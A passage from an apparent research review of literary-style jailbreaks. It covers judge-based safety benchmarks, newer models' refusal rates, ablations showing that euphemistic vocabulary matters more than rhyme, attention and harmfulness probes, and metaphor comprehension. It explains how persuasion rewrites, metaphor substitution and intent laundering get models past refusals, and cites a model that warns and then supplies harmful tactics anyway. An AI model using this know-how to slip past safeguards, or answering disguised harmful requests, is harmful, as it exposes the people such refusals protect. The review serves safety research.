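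The judges may also have been stricter this time. Three models voted on each answer and were instructed to choose "unsafe" whenever they were uncertain. An answer counted as safe only if it explicitly or implicitly refused the harmful request. If a model missed the hidden request and wrote a harmless essay on theology, the essay did not clearly meet that condition, so the judges could have marked it unsafe. Models are much more likely to misread a rewritten prompt this way than a plain one, so the rule about uncertainty could inflate the gap.

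It is unlikely to explain most of it. Suppose that the rewriting had no effect, and that the judges caught every unsafe answer. By the formula for the expected rate, their false-positive rate would then have to be

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{0.5514 - 0.0384}{1 - 0.0384} \approx 0.53$$

That is, the judges would have to mislabel more than half of the safe answers. If they mislabeled 20% of them, the true figure would be about 44%. Unlike the poetry study, the benchmark paper describes human review only of answers on which the judges had no majority or flagged a doubt, so the judges' error rate is unknown. All three judges were also among the models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, had written the prompts.

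### Models released since the benchmark

The benchmark covers models current in spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading companies have since replaced most of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, dates from November. There seem to be no public figures comparable to those of Galisai and colleagues on poems or other literary styles for the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. There are many tests of other jailbreaks, and they show progress against some kinds of disguise but not all.

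OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and computer security that other AI models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that was not used to produce Astra's training data, which makes them a fair test of whether the training generalises. Astra refused them at a high rate. In a separate account of the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreaks for computer attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement comes from the design of the test, because prompts selected for defeating older models lower those models' scores. OpenAI does not break the results down by style, so it is unclear whether any of the prompts were literary.

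In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) independently tested three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, with 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models called the answer harmful. Fixed disguises, such as codes, ciphers and stock role-play, had almost stopped working. They succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5, with nearly 47,000 attempts on each. Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1.

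Persuasion worked more often. In this attack, another language model rewrites the request once, in ordinary language, so that it seems to have an acceptable purpose. Like a literary rewriting, it changes the framing and needs only one message, but it uses no literary style. Its success rate was 3.00% against Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own tests of Mythos 5.1 (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards). Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Newer models are evidently not always more robust, so the Claude models' lead in the spring benchmark may not carry over to their successors.

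Franco also read some of the answers that the judges had unanimously called harmful. About a fifth of the confirmed cases opened with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful content. In one reply, the model declined to help with what it called emotional abuse, then listed the manipulative tactics as things "to recognise". Failure to understand the request cannot explain such a reply, because the model explicitly identified the harm and still helped.

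These percentages cannot be compared with those of the humanities benchmark. Opus 4.8's combined rate for persuasion and an adaptive attack was 5.76% under Franco's rule, which required four of five judges to agree. The rate would have been 10.39% if one judge had been enough and 1.37% if all five had been required. Opus 4.6 scored 15.6% in the benchmark, which used different requests, different attacks and a majority vote of three judges who were told to err towards "unsafe". The later model's lower figure is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has solved the problem of literary style.

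FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares models from four companies, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and focuses on weapons and computer attacks. Its testers found that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer before answering, because they have more chance to notice that something is wrong. This fits the earlier result for Kimi K2 Thinking, which was safer on poems than the ordinary Kimi K2. Longer reasoning could make a model either safer or less safe on an interpretive exercise, since it also gives the model more chance to work out the hidden content it has been asked to find.

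*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a new benchmark for open models from the consortium behind AILuminate, tested eight of them on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then under eleven known attacks. The unsafe rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a far smaller increase than literary rewriting produced. The consortium does not publish the attacks, partly so that developers cannot train against them. Auditors and researchers it has authorised can examine them, but the published results do not show whether any were literary. The analysis also leaves out a twelfth attack, from a category named "Content Framing & Deception", because the automatic judges could not handle it. Judging by its name, that category is the most likely to include literary attacks.

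Three of the larger models in that test gave fewer unsafe answers to attack prompts than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons. The models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the altered prompts. They may also have refused any prompt that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. The judges or the settings for generating answers may also have affected the results. If a model refuses prompts because they look like known attacks, a literary prompt such as a theological debate might get past it, since it does not resemble one.

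A model that scores well against conventional attacks can still do poorly against literary ones. In *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety tests, Qwen3.5-27B scored 99.46 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, the best result of any model listed. That score combines results on ciphers, a collection of established jailbreaks and an attack that keeps rewriting its prompt after each refusal. The same model gave unsafe answers to 29.3% of the rewritten prompts in the humanities benchmark. gpt-oss-120b scored 91.92 in *aiXamine* and gave unsafe answers to 55.6% of the humanities prompts. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the exact differences mean little, but a near-perfect score on conventional attacks did not make a model safe against literary ones.

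## Which features of a poem weaken refusal

The poetry experiment measured the combined effect of rhyme, metre, word order, imagery and vocabulary. In May 2026, Olga Sorokoletova and others from the same group tried to separate these effects in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*. Their experiments on one model, Qwen3-14B, suggest that vocabulary matters more than rhyme or metre. Poems tended to succeed when they avoided the words that harmful requests usually contain. The paper's conclusions about what happens inside the model rest on weaker evidence.

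### Removing and adding poetic devices

The main experiment was an ablation, which means removing one part of something to see what changes. It was meant to explain why Qwen3-14B's unsafe rate rose from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues sorted the devices in the poems into three levels, drawing on the literary theorist Yury Lotman. The first level covers word choice, syntax and sound effects such as alliteration. The second covers rhyme, metre and stanza form, and the third imagery and figurative language.

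For each device or combination of devices, the experiment used 30 poems, each paired with its prose original. The device was removed from poems that had drawn unsafe answers and added to prose requests that had drawn safe ones. If a device causes jailbreaks, removing it should lead to refusals and adding it should lead to unsafe answers.

On average, an edit of this kind changed the safety label of about 16% of the answers, in both directions. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers. Those seven changed because alarming words had been replaced with synonyms to make the prose rhyme, not because of the rhyme itself.

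The team therefore tested vocabulary directly. In one version, they moved the harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In another, they substituted moderately neutral terms. Only the first version consistently changed the safety of the answers, although the paper gives no counts for it. Suppose again that a model must never give out cake recipes, and that a poem asks for one without using the word "cake". Based on these results, removing the poem's rhymes would usually make no difference, but adding the word "cake" would often bring a refusal.

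Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient for a jailbreak. They attribute successful jailbreaks to an accumulation of stylistic irregularities, combined with euphemisms for harmful things.

The ablation supports the claim that rhyme is not essential. For 5 changes in 30, the Wilson interval runs from about 7% to 34%, so rhyme alone is unlikely to account for more than about a third of the poems' successes. Its real contribution could be close to zero, because all the poems in this test began with unsafe answers and all the prose requests with safe ones. Even an edit that changed answers at random could only have moved them in the predicted direction. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary rewording also changes some answers, so some of the 16% may come from the editing itself. A fair control would be an edit of similar size that kept every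 poetic device.

The evidence that poetic devices have a cumulative effect is weaker. The paper's example is a poem about computer intrusion, which still drew unsafe answers after the team removed several metrical devices and left only a short metaphorical version. The answer became safe once nearly all the devices were gone, but that last step also restored the plain wording, so vocabulary alone could explain the change. In other versions of the poem, adding or removing purely figurative passages made no difference. A better test would add devices one at a time while keeping the vocabulary fixed.

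Part of the 36-point gap between prose and verse may also come from the instruction to mask the requests. The same paper found hardly any gap in a smaller set of 20 hand-labelled pairs, which the team used to set up its methods. Seven of the poems and six of the prose versions drew unsafe answers. With so few prompts, the true rates could still be far apart, since the intervals run from about 18% to 57% for verse and from 15% to 52% for prose. The set covers the same four topics as the 20 handwritten poems in the original poetry study and may consist of the same poems. If it does, it provides the prose baseline that study lacked, at least for one model, and much of the poems' success may have come from the requests themselves.

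### Metaphor as decoration and as disguise

In *from Benign import Toxic*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an attack built on metaphor against GPT-4o. It succeeded about 92% of the time, but only about 53% of the time when they removed the metaphorical mapping and kept the rest of the method. This seems to conflict with the finding that figurative passages could be present or absent without affecting safety.

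The two ablations removed different things, however. A metaphor can decorate a request or replace the words that would reveal what is being asked. Sorokoletova and colleagues removed figurative passages from a poem whose other lines still avoided plain wording, while Yan and colleagues removed the substitution that concealed the request. The first change had little effect and the second had a large one, as expected if refusal depends on the alarming words.

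Each poem was also a single message, whereas the metaphor attack could continue over several messages and had up to three attempts. Without metaphor, that attack still succeeded 53% of the time, so metaphor was not strictly necessary there either. The 39-point drop measures only what metaphor added to this one attack, and a metaphor in a single message could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Alarming words and harmful aims

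If vocabulary matters this much, models may be refusing harmful words more than harmful requests. Some evidence from outside poetry suggests this. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) removed the openly alarming language from requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, and their average success rate across ten models rose from about 4% to 88%. The paper also changed the context of the requests, so removing the alarming language may not account for the whole rise.

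Tests on small open models suggest the opposite. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary separately and found that refusal depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. Alarming words had a smaller effect, leading the models to refuse some harmless requests.

Both results can be right, because a request can lose its alarming words and still state its aim clearly. "Pilfer" is milder than "steal", for example, but its meaning is just as clear. A metaphor can both remove the alarming word and obscure the aim. The ablation on Qwen3-14B did not fully separate these two effects. But if "moderately neutral terms" in its second vocabulary test means milder words for the same things, the test suggests that mild wording alone was not enough to change the model's behaviour, which fits Kwon's result.

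Vocabulary can also change why a model refuses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers removed explicit harm terms from requests but kept their structure, the model's stated reason for refusing changed. The paper also distinguishes safety refusals from ability refusals, in which the model says it cannot do the task.

### Reading the model's attention

The other half of *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words to produce the next one. A model passes the tokens of a text through a stack of layers, each with many attention heads. For every new token, each head assigns a weight to every earlier token and combines information from them according to those weights. If a model is continuing "The cake was too sweet, so she threw it", one head might put most of its weight on "cake".

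To compute the weights, a head derives a list of numbers *q* from the current position, representing what to look for, and a list *k*ᵢ from each earlier token *i*, representing what that token offers. The weight on token *i* is

$$a_i=\frac{\exp\left(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where *d* is the length of those lists. The closer the match between *q* and *k*ᵢ, the larger the weight. The weights of each head always add up to 1.

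Qwen3-14B has 40 layers with 40 heads each. Sorokoletova and colleagues recorded the attention weights for the first 50 tokens of every answer, which gives 80,000 sets of weights per prompt. To make this manageable, they kept only the largest weight that any head in a layer gave to each token of the prompt. They then averaged the results within three stages of the answer (early, middle and late), four groups of layers and six kinds of token: figurative wording, the harmful request itself, technical terms, scene-setting, function words such as "the" and "of", and punctuation. Language models labelled the first three kinds, and fixed rules labelled the rest.

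Three stages, four groups and six kinds make 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers for each prompt. One of them measures how much layers 5 and 6 attended to figurative wording early in the answer.

The team then trained linear probes on these numbers. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tests whether some piece of information is easy to read from a model's internal activity. It multiplies each feature *f*ᵢ by a learned weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results to a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

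$$P(\text{verse})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(b+\sum_{i=1}^{72} w_i f_i\right)}}$$

The probes were trained on some of the prompts and tested on others. One was trained to distinguish verse from prose, and two more to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, one for prose and one for verse.

| Task | Probe's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner class |
|---|---|---|
| Telling verse from prose | 98.5% | 50% |
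| Telling safe from unsafe answers to prose | 67.3% | 50% |
| Telling safe from unsafe answers to verse | 65.8% | 53% |

More complex classifiers did no better on the safety tasks, apart from a difference of about one point for verse. Sorokoletova and colleagues infer that Qwen3-14B recognises poetry well, and that jailbreaks succeed because this recognition is largely separate from how it detects harm.

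The 98.5% score for verse is less informative than it looks, because the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so each token gets less attention on average in a longer prompt: 0.01 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but about 0.003 in one of 330. The team averaged over tokens to correct for length, but that average still falls as the prompt grows. The most important features were attention to punctuation and to function words, and high values of both indicated prose. Shorter prompts would produce that pattern whether or not the model recognised poetry. Line breaks also counted as punctuation, so attention to punctuation in the poems was divided among many more tokens. A comparison with prose of the same length would show how much of the score is due to verse.

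The low score for safety is also hard to interpret. The features come from 50 tokens of the model's answer, and a person reading those tokens could usually tell a refusal from a set of instructions. The model's activity must therefore contain much more information about safety than the 72 numbers preserve. Averaging may have removed some of it, since one of the four groups combines 33 of the 40 layers. That group includes all the late layers, where Chua and colleagues found that the internal patterns for harmfulness and refusal diverge most in a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the main safety signal lies in parts of the network they did not examine.

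Attention to the harmful request contributed most to the probe's safety predictions for both prose and verse. Attention to figurative wording pushed the predictions towards a safe answer in verse and an unsafe one in prose. The verse result would fit a model that refuses once it has followed the metaphor, but the evidence for this is weak because the probe is wrong a third of the time.

These results come from one mid-sized model with its reasoning mode switched off. The team expects other models to share the mechanism, partly because poems work on so many models and partly because of a recent hypothesis that neural networks converge on similar internal structures, but neither argument replaces testing a second model. The gap between the two versions of Kimi K2 suggests that reasoning in particular could change the result.

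### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show whether attention causes a model's behaviour. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention is often a poor guide to why a model makes a prediction. They tested models that classify text, for example by judging whether a film review is negative, and found that randomly shuffling the attention weights often barely changed the output. They could also construct very different weights that led to practically the same prediction. If a model reaches the same verdict while attending to entirely different words, a map of its attention doesn't explain that verdict.

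Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. A model would not necessarily learn a set of weights constructed for a single prediction. The constructed weights also performed poorly when tested as a guide for another model, which suggests that the original weights contained useful information. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless for explanation, which is a weaker claim than that attention explains behaviour.

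Both papers studied an older generation of models. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests the question more directly, in models that generate text, by shifting 16% to 24% of the attention from some tokens to others and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Nobody has reported such an intervention for harmful poems. Sorokoletova and colleagues changed only the prompts and observed the attention.

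Their probes therefore support only a claim about correlation. In Qwen3-14B, attention patterns differed between prompts in verse and prompts in prose, but those patterns predicted safety poorly. The probes do not show that the patterns made the model answer, or that the model used information about the format at all. The same caution applies to research on other parts of a model. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) could separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones by the activity in particular layers, but they explicitly do not conclude that those layers cause the jailbreaks.

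### Rare styles and familiar ones

According to the mismatched generalisation account, a style weakens refusal because it is rare in safety training. Work on more ordinary styles suggests that rarity is only part of the reason. A style may also weaken refusal because it often appears in harmless requests in a model's training data.

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) studied style phrases, which specify the form of an answer, such as "create a list of" in "create a list of healthy snacks". It tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks, giving each request with and without its style phrase. The phrases made 32 of the models less safe on average.

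In a smaller test, the team added requests for six different styles to the same 50 harmful aims. Asking for a list raised the average attack success rate by 1.5 percentage points, asking for a poem by 10, and asking for Shakespearean English by 29. Only 19 of the 36 models became less safe when asked for a poem, compared with 31 for Shakespearean English. The archaic theological style was also the most effective in the humanities benchmark, although there the prompt itself was archaic. In the smaller test, the prompts were in plain prose and asked for an archaic answer, so the harmful words were still visible. Archaic style therefore cannot weaken refusal only by avoiding alarming words.

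Xiao and colleagues tested the role of familiarity by training three models, each on 10,000 harmless instructions that asked for poems. Harmful requests that asked for poems then succeeded 28 to 39 percentage points more often. Harmless training in any style tends to weaken refusals somewhat, but in further tests on one of the models, success rates rose most when the harmful requests matched the training style. A paraphrase of the style request also raised the success rate, so the model had learned more than the exact wording.

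The explanations based on familiarity and rarity are compatible if the effect depends on what a style appears with in training. A model that has seen thousands of harmless requests for poems, but hardly any refusals of harmful ones, may learn to associate poems with complying. If so, a developer who adds more poetry to a model's ordinary training without adding refusals in the same form could make the problem worse. This conclusion is firmer for requests that ask for a poem than for requests written as one, because Xiao and colleagues tested only requests that ask for a poem.

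In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that models also learn to link certain grammatical patterns with certain subjects, and that this link can sometimes override what a sentence means. In a case study, such patterns got past refusals in GPT-4o and an open model, OLMo-2-7B. Verse often rearranges normal word order, so it could break a link between a grammatical pattern and refusal, but the study did not test poems. Tone also affects refusal. In *Say It Differently* (2025), harmful requests that expressed fear, compassion or curiosity drew more unsafe answers than openly hostile ones. Poems usually have a tone, but the ablation on Qwen3-14B did not isolate that feature either.

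Xiao and colleagues also found that models that attended more to the style phrase than to the harmful content tended to lose more safety, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly). They acknowledge that researchers disagree about what attention can explain. Their finding is compatible with the safety probes' weak results, because it compares average behaviour between models, while the probes were used to predict individual answers from a single model.

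### Signals of harm and refusal

A more direct way to find out why poems succeed is to look at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Researchers commonly reduce them to a single harmfulness score. They average the hidden states *h* for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the harmfulness direction *v*. The score of a new prompt *x* is then

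$$s(x)=h(x)\cdot v,\qquad v=\frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert}$$

Unlike an attention map, this direction lends itself to a causal test, in which researchers add it to the hidden states or remove it and see whether refusals change. Zhao and colleagues used this method to strengthen the harmfulness and refusal patterns.

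Some attacks seem to leave a model's representation of harm largely intact. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that signals of harmfulness remained easier to separate than signals of refusal during attacks spread over several messages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) similarly concludes that models still represent a harmful request as harmful when it is written in a language that is scarce in training data, but often fail to act on that representation. If poems work the same way, the model still represents the request as harmful but fails to refuse it.

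Poems could also work differently from translations, because a metaphor may leave the harmful aim unstated, while a translation normally states it as literally as the original does. The rewording attack that Chua and colleagues examined suppressed the harm signal, and Kwon notes that other attacks which alter the prompt can weaken it too. Results from Bisconti and colleagues' experiment with handwritten stories are consistent with this. Even the models that resisted rarely named the harmful content, and tended to decline in general terms or give a minimal answer. Bisconti and colleagues suspect that such refusals came more from general caution than from recognition of the attack.

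No published study seems to have measured the harmfulness score on poems and their prose originals. If the score stayed high on poems that drew unsafe answers, the model would have detected the harm but failed to refuse. If the score fell, the wording would have kept the model from detecting the harm, and restoring the alarming words should raise the score again. Sorokoletova and colleagues propose a related experiment in which researchers would look for a direction that corresponds to processing verse, weaken it, and see whether refusals return.

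Either experiment would need harmless poems as well as harmful ones, because a probe trained only on harmful poems and harmless prose could score well just by detecting verse. *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) pairs each request that a model should refuse with a harmless one, and uses a language model to rewrite each in the other's style before training its probes. This makes it harder for the probes to rely on style.

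## How people and models understand metaphor

For about fifty years, psychologists have studied how people work out what a metaphor stands for, and their theories help predict which metaphors a reader will find hard. The best current models interpret short metaphors very well. But nobody seems to have taken one set of harmful requests written as metaphors and measured both how often a model understands them and how often it refuses them.

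### Does the literal meaning come first?

According to an older view dating back to the philosophers Paul Grice and John Searle, a listener first works out the literal meaning of a sentence and looks for another only if the literal one makes no sense. Someone who hears "My job is a jail" would briefly consider a job with cells and guards, reject the idea, and only then think of confinement. If so, people should be able to ignore a metaphor whenever the literal meaning is all they need.

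Glucksberg, Gildea and Bookin tested this in *On Understanding Nonliteral Speech* (1982). Participants judged as quickly as they could whether short sentences were literally true or false. Some of the false sentences made good metaphors, such as "Some jobs are jails". Others recombined the same words without making a metaphor, such as "Some flutes are jails". The correct answer to both was "false", and on the older view both should have been equally easy, because participants could answer as soon as they found the literal meaning to be false.

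Participants took longer to reject the metaphors as false. The figurative meaning evidently came to mind unprompted, and because it was true in a sense, it interfered with answering "false". Readers therefore look for another meaning without waiting for the literal one to fail.

The experiment used short sentences and easy metaphors, so it does not show that metaphors are always as quick to understand as literal sentences, or that the literal meaning plays no part. A long allegory with an unfamiliar comparison may take deliberate effort to understand.

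### How a metaphor carries meaning across

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) describes how people understand analogies, and she later applied it to metaphor. The theory distinguishes attributes, which describe one thing (a fire is hot), from relations, which connect two or more (a spark lights the grass). In her account, a reader matches each element of the source to a single element of the target and prefers to carry over relations rather than attributes. Relations that belong to a connected system, especially a causal one, take priority over isolated facts.

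Take "Gossip is a wildfire". Wildfire is the source and gossip the target.

| Wildfire | Gossip |
|---|---|
| A spark reaches dry grass | A remark reaches an eager listener |
| Fire spreads from each plant to its neighbours | The story spreads from each person to their friends |
| The spark causes the spread | The remark causes the spread |
| A strip of bare ground stops the fire | A few discreet people stop the story |

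In Gentner's kind of notation, the first three rows become one structure:

$$\text{CAUSE}\big(\text{REACH}(\text{spark},\text{grass}),\ \text{SPREAD}(\text{fire},\text{plants})\big)$$

$$\downarrow$$

$$\text{CAUSE}\big(\text{REACH}(\text{remark},\text{listener}),\ \text{SPREAD}(\text{story},\text{friends})\big)$$

The relations stay the same when the objects change. Readers don't carry over heat, smoke or the colour orange, because these have no role in the causal system. The last row of the table is an inference. The sentence doesn't mention discreet people, but a reader who knows how firebreaks work can predict that such people would stop gossip. An allegorical request relies on such inferences because the text describes only the source, and the reader has to supply the facts about the target.

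Some metaphors carry over only one property, as in "The computer is a turtle", which means that the computer is slow. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Probing Semantic Alignment, Lexical Invariance, and Syntactic Influence in LLM Metaphor Processing* to show how a reader can misinterpret a metaphor. Turtles also live a long time, and nothing in the sentence rules out that meaning.

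### New metaphors and familiar ones

Rachel Giora's graded salience hypothesis (1997) distinguishes meanings by how salient they are rather than by whether they are literal or figurative. A meaning is salient if it is in a person's mental dictionary and is common, familiar or typical. Salient meanings come to mind first, even when the context favours another. For "spill the beans", the salient meaning is revealing a secret. For a new metaphor, it is usually the literal meaning, so the older view that literal meanings come first may be roughly right about new metaphors but wrong about familiar ones.

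Bowdle and Gentner, in *The Career of Metaphor* (2005), explain how a new metaphor becomes familiar. A reader first understands it by comparing source and target, as structure mapping describes. If many people use the same source in the same way, the word for that source gains a second, more abstract meaning. "Jail" can now mean any confining situation, so a reader can place a job in that category without comparing it to a prison. Their experiments supported this account. People preferred new comparisons as similes ("X is like Y") but were more willing to accept familiar ones as metaphors ("X is Y"). Reading several similes with the same unfamiliar source also made people more willing to accept that source in a metaphor. Glucksberg and Haught (2006) objected that readers can understand some new metaphors directly as categories, so novelty may matter less than how apt the metaphor is.

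Language models are also sensitive to this difference, at least in their predictions. Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word *w* is after the words before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w)=-\log P(w\mid \text{preceding words})$$

One study compared the surprisal of about 15,000 metaphorical words in real texts with people's ratings of how novel the metaphors were. For the smallest GPT-2 model, a novel metaphor was more surprising than a conventional one in 82% of randomly chosen pairs. For a much larger model, with 14 billion parameters, the figure was 74%. On sentences that researchers or another model had written for the purpose, larger models did better than smaller ones. Surprisal is therefore a moderate guide to novelty, and it does not show whether a model can interpret the metaphor.

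The distinction between familiar and new metaphors matters for safety because a metaphor has to be fairly new to disguise a harmful request. If everyone already used a metaphor for some crime, dictionaries and training data would include the criminal meaning, and safety training could treat the word like any other alarming word. An attacker needs a metaphor that the model has to work out, so high scores on familiar metaphors are weak evidence of how well a model would understand such a request.

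### What the early benchmarks measured

Most tests of metaphor in language models measure whether a model can identify the plain meaning of a short sentence. Fig-QA, which Emmy Liu and others released in 2022, pairs metaphors that begin alike but have opposite meanings, such as "The computer is a race car" and "The computer is a turtle". The model has to choose whether the computer runs fast or slow. MUNCH, from 2024, uses real texts and focuses on single words. Many of its metaphors are so conventional that few readers would notice them, such as "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated", where the literal alternative is "petitioned".

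By 2025, large models scored well on several tests of this sort. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, asked whether the scores reflected an understanding of metaphor. They gave seven open models 4,315 pairs of sentences from Fig-QA and four other datasets. The models had to decide whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. "Her mind is a steel trap", for example, implies that she remembers everything. As a control, the researchers had another language model, Command R+, rewrite the metaphorical sentences in literal words. If metaphor makes these pairs difficult, the literal versions should be easier.

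They were harder for the best model, Qwen2.5-72B. The table also gives the average number of single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other, which roughly measures how much their wording differs.

| Dataset | Correct with metaphor, % | Correct with literal paraphrase, % | Changes, metaphor | Changes, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.4 | 88.6 | 6 | 24 |
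| IMPLI | 95.0 | 87.6 | 12 | 35 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.5 | 88.6 | 101 | 108 |
| FLUTE | 87.5 | 86.7 | 24 | 37 |
| Fig-QA | 85.2 | 80.6 | 27 | 36 |

In most of these datasets, people or models wrote the second sentence by replacing a few words of the first, so the two were nearly identical. The paraphrases were longer and shared fewer words with the first sentences. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that word overlap and sentence length affect the scores more than metaphor does. They also conclude that the models' apparent understanding of metaphor combines such surface cues with knowledge of the language and examples in the prompt.

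The two datasets with the most overlap have the highest scores. But Meta4XNLI, the only one of the five with naturally written text, has by far the least overlap and still has the third-highest score. Its sentences are about twice as long, which inflates the count of changes, but even per word they overlap less than the others. The study did not vary overlap while holding everything else fixed, so it shows only that overlap and accuracy tend to rise together.

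The paper's averages exaggerate the effect. For Qwen2.5-72B, they are 92.1% with metaphor and 85.9% without, but the first leaves out Fig-QA and the second leaves out Meta4XNLI. Over all five datasets, the averages are 90.7% and 86.4%, a gap of about four points instead of six.

Some of that gap also comes from faulty paraphrases. Command R+ turned the steel-trap sentence into "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", which keeps a metaphor ("sharp") and no longer quite implies that she remembers everything. In another pair it changed a fashion designer's "muse" into a model, so the conclusion that she was a muse no longer followed. Qwen2.5-72B's answer that it did not follow was correct for the new sentence but counted as an error.

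The small models' results on Fig-QA suggest that metaphor did affect their performance. All four, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, scored 1.5 to 7 points higher on the literal versions, even though those versions overlapped less. All three large models did better on the metaphors. Fig-QA contains creative comparisons that its human writers invented, so one would expect weaker models to struggle with it.

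Ye and colleagues reported a much worse result using Fig-QA material. They gave seven models a metaphor, its correct meaning and three sentences with the opposite meaning. The models chose correctly only 46% to 52% of the time, which they call near chance, although random guessing among four options would give 25%. The result is hard to believe. One item compares a blanket's insulation to that of a wet tissue, and GPT-4o should easily recognize that the blanket does not keep anyone warm. Strong and weak models also scored almost the same. An answer key that was wrong for half the items would produce similar results.

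Their other tests are more informative. They asked models to suggest literal substitutes for metaphorical words, once with the sentence and once with the word alone. The two sets of suggestions overlapped heavily, even for many novel metaphors. Models may be relying on stock associations rather than context, although Ye and colleagues note that both can lead to the same answer. In a third test, they replaced the metaphorical word with a near-synonym of the wrong part of speech, such as a noun where a verb belonged. The share of sentences that DeepSeek-R1 labelled metaphorical rose from 29% to 46%, so the model seems to have treated bad grammar as a sign of metaphor.

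Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, studied models of the same generation. Eight models from 7 to 72 billion parameters were right 70% to 86% of the time when judging whether a paraphrase matched a simplified Fig-QA sentence such as "The politician is a wall". They also found directions in the models' hidden states that distinguish metaphorical from literal uses of a word. Shifting a model's activity along these directions made it more likely to explain an adjective such as "warm" in its metaphorical or its literal sense, depending on the shift. Researchers could use such a direction to test metaphor with the weakening experiment that Sorokoletova and colleagues proposed for verse, though Li and colleagues used only harmless sentences.

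### How well current models do

The newest results for text come from *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test in English and Mandarin Chinese published in November. Each metaphor item offers five interpretations, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | English metaphors, % correct | Chinese metaphors, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90 | 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 | 90 |
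| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77 | 90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67 | 88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45 | 33 |

Judging by the scores, there were only 20 metaphors in each language, each tested with three wordings of the instructions. For a model that gets 18 of 20 right, the Wilson interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, though they are clearly ahead of the smallest Llama. The English items come from a collection that has been public since 2023, so models may have seen some of them in training. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the strongest models may do better in normal use.

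Cao and colleagues collected no human scores for the metaphors, but ten native speakers of each language took a harder part of the test, which uses longer dialogues from television comedies to test jokes, irony and hints. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than the native speakers in five of the six comparisons, while the other models mostly scored lower. The models' errors were more often literal readings than people's errors were. In the Chinese dialogues with irony, 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of the human errors. This resembles the reader in the older theory who gets no further than the literal meaning, but Cao and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that models may choose the literal option because it usually repeats words from the dialogue.

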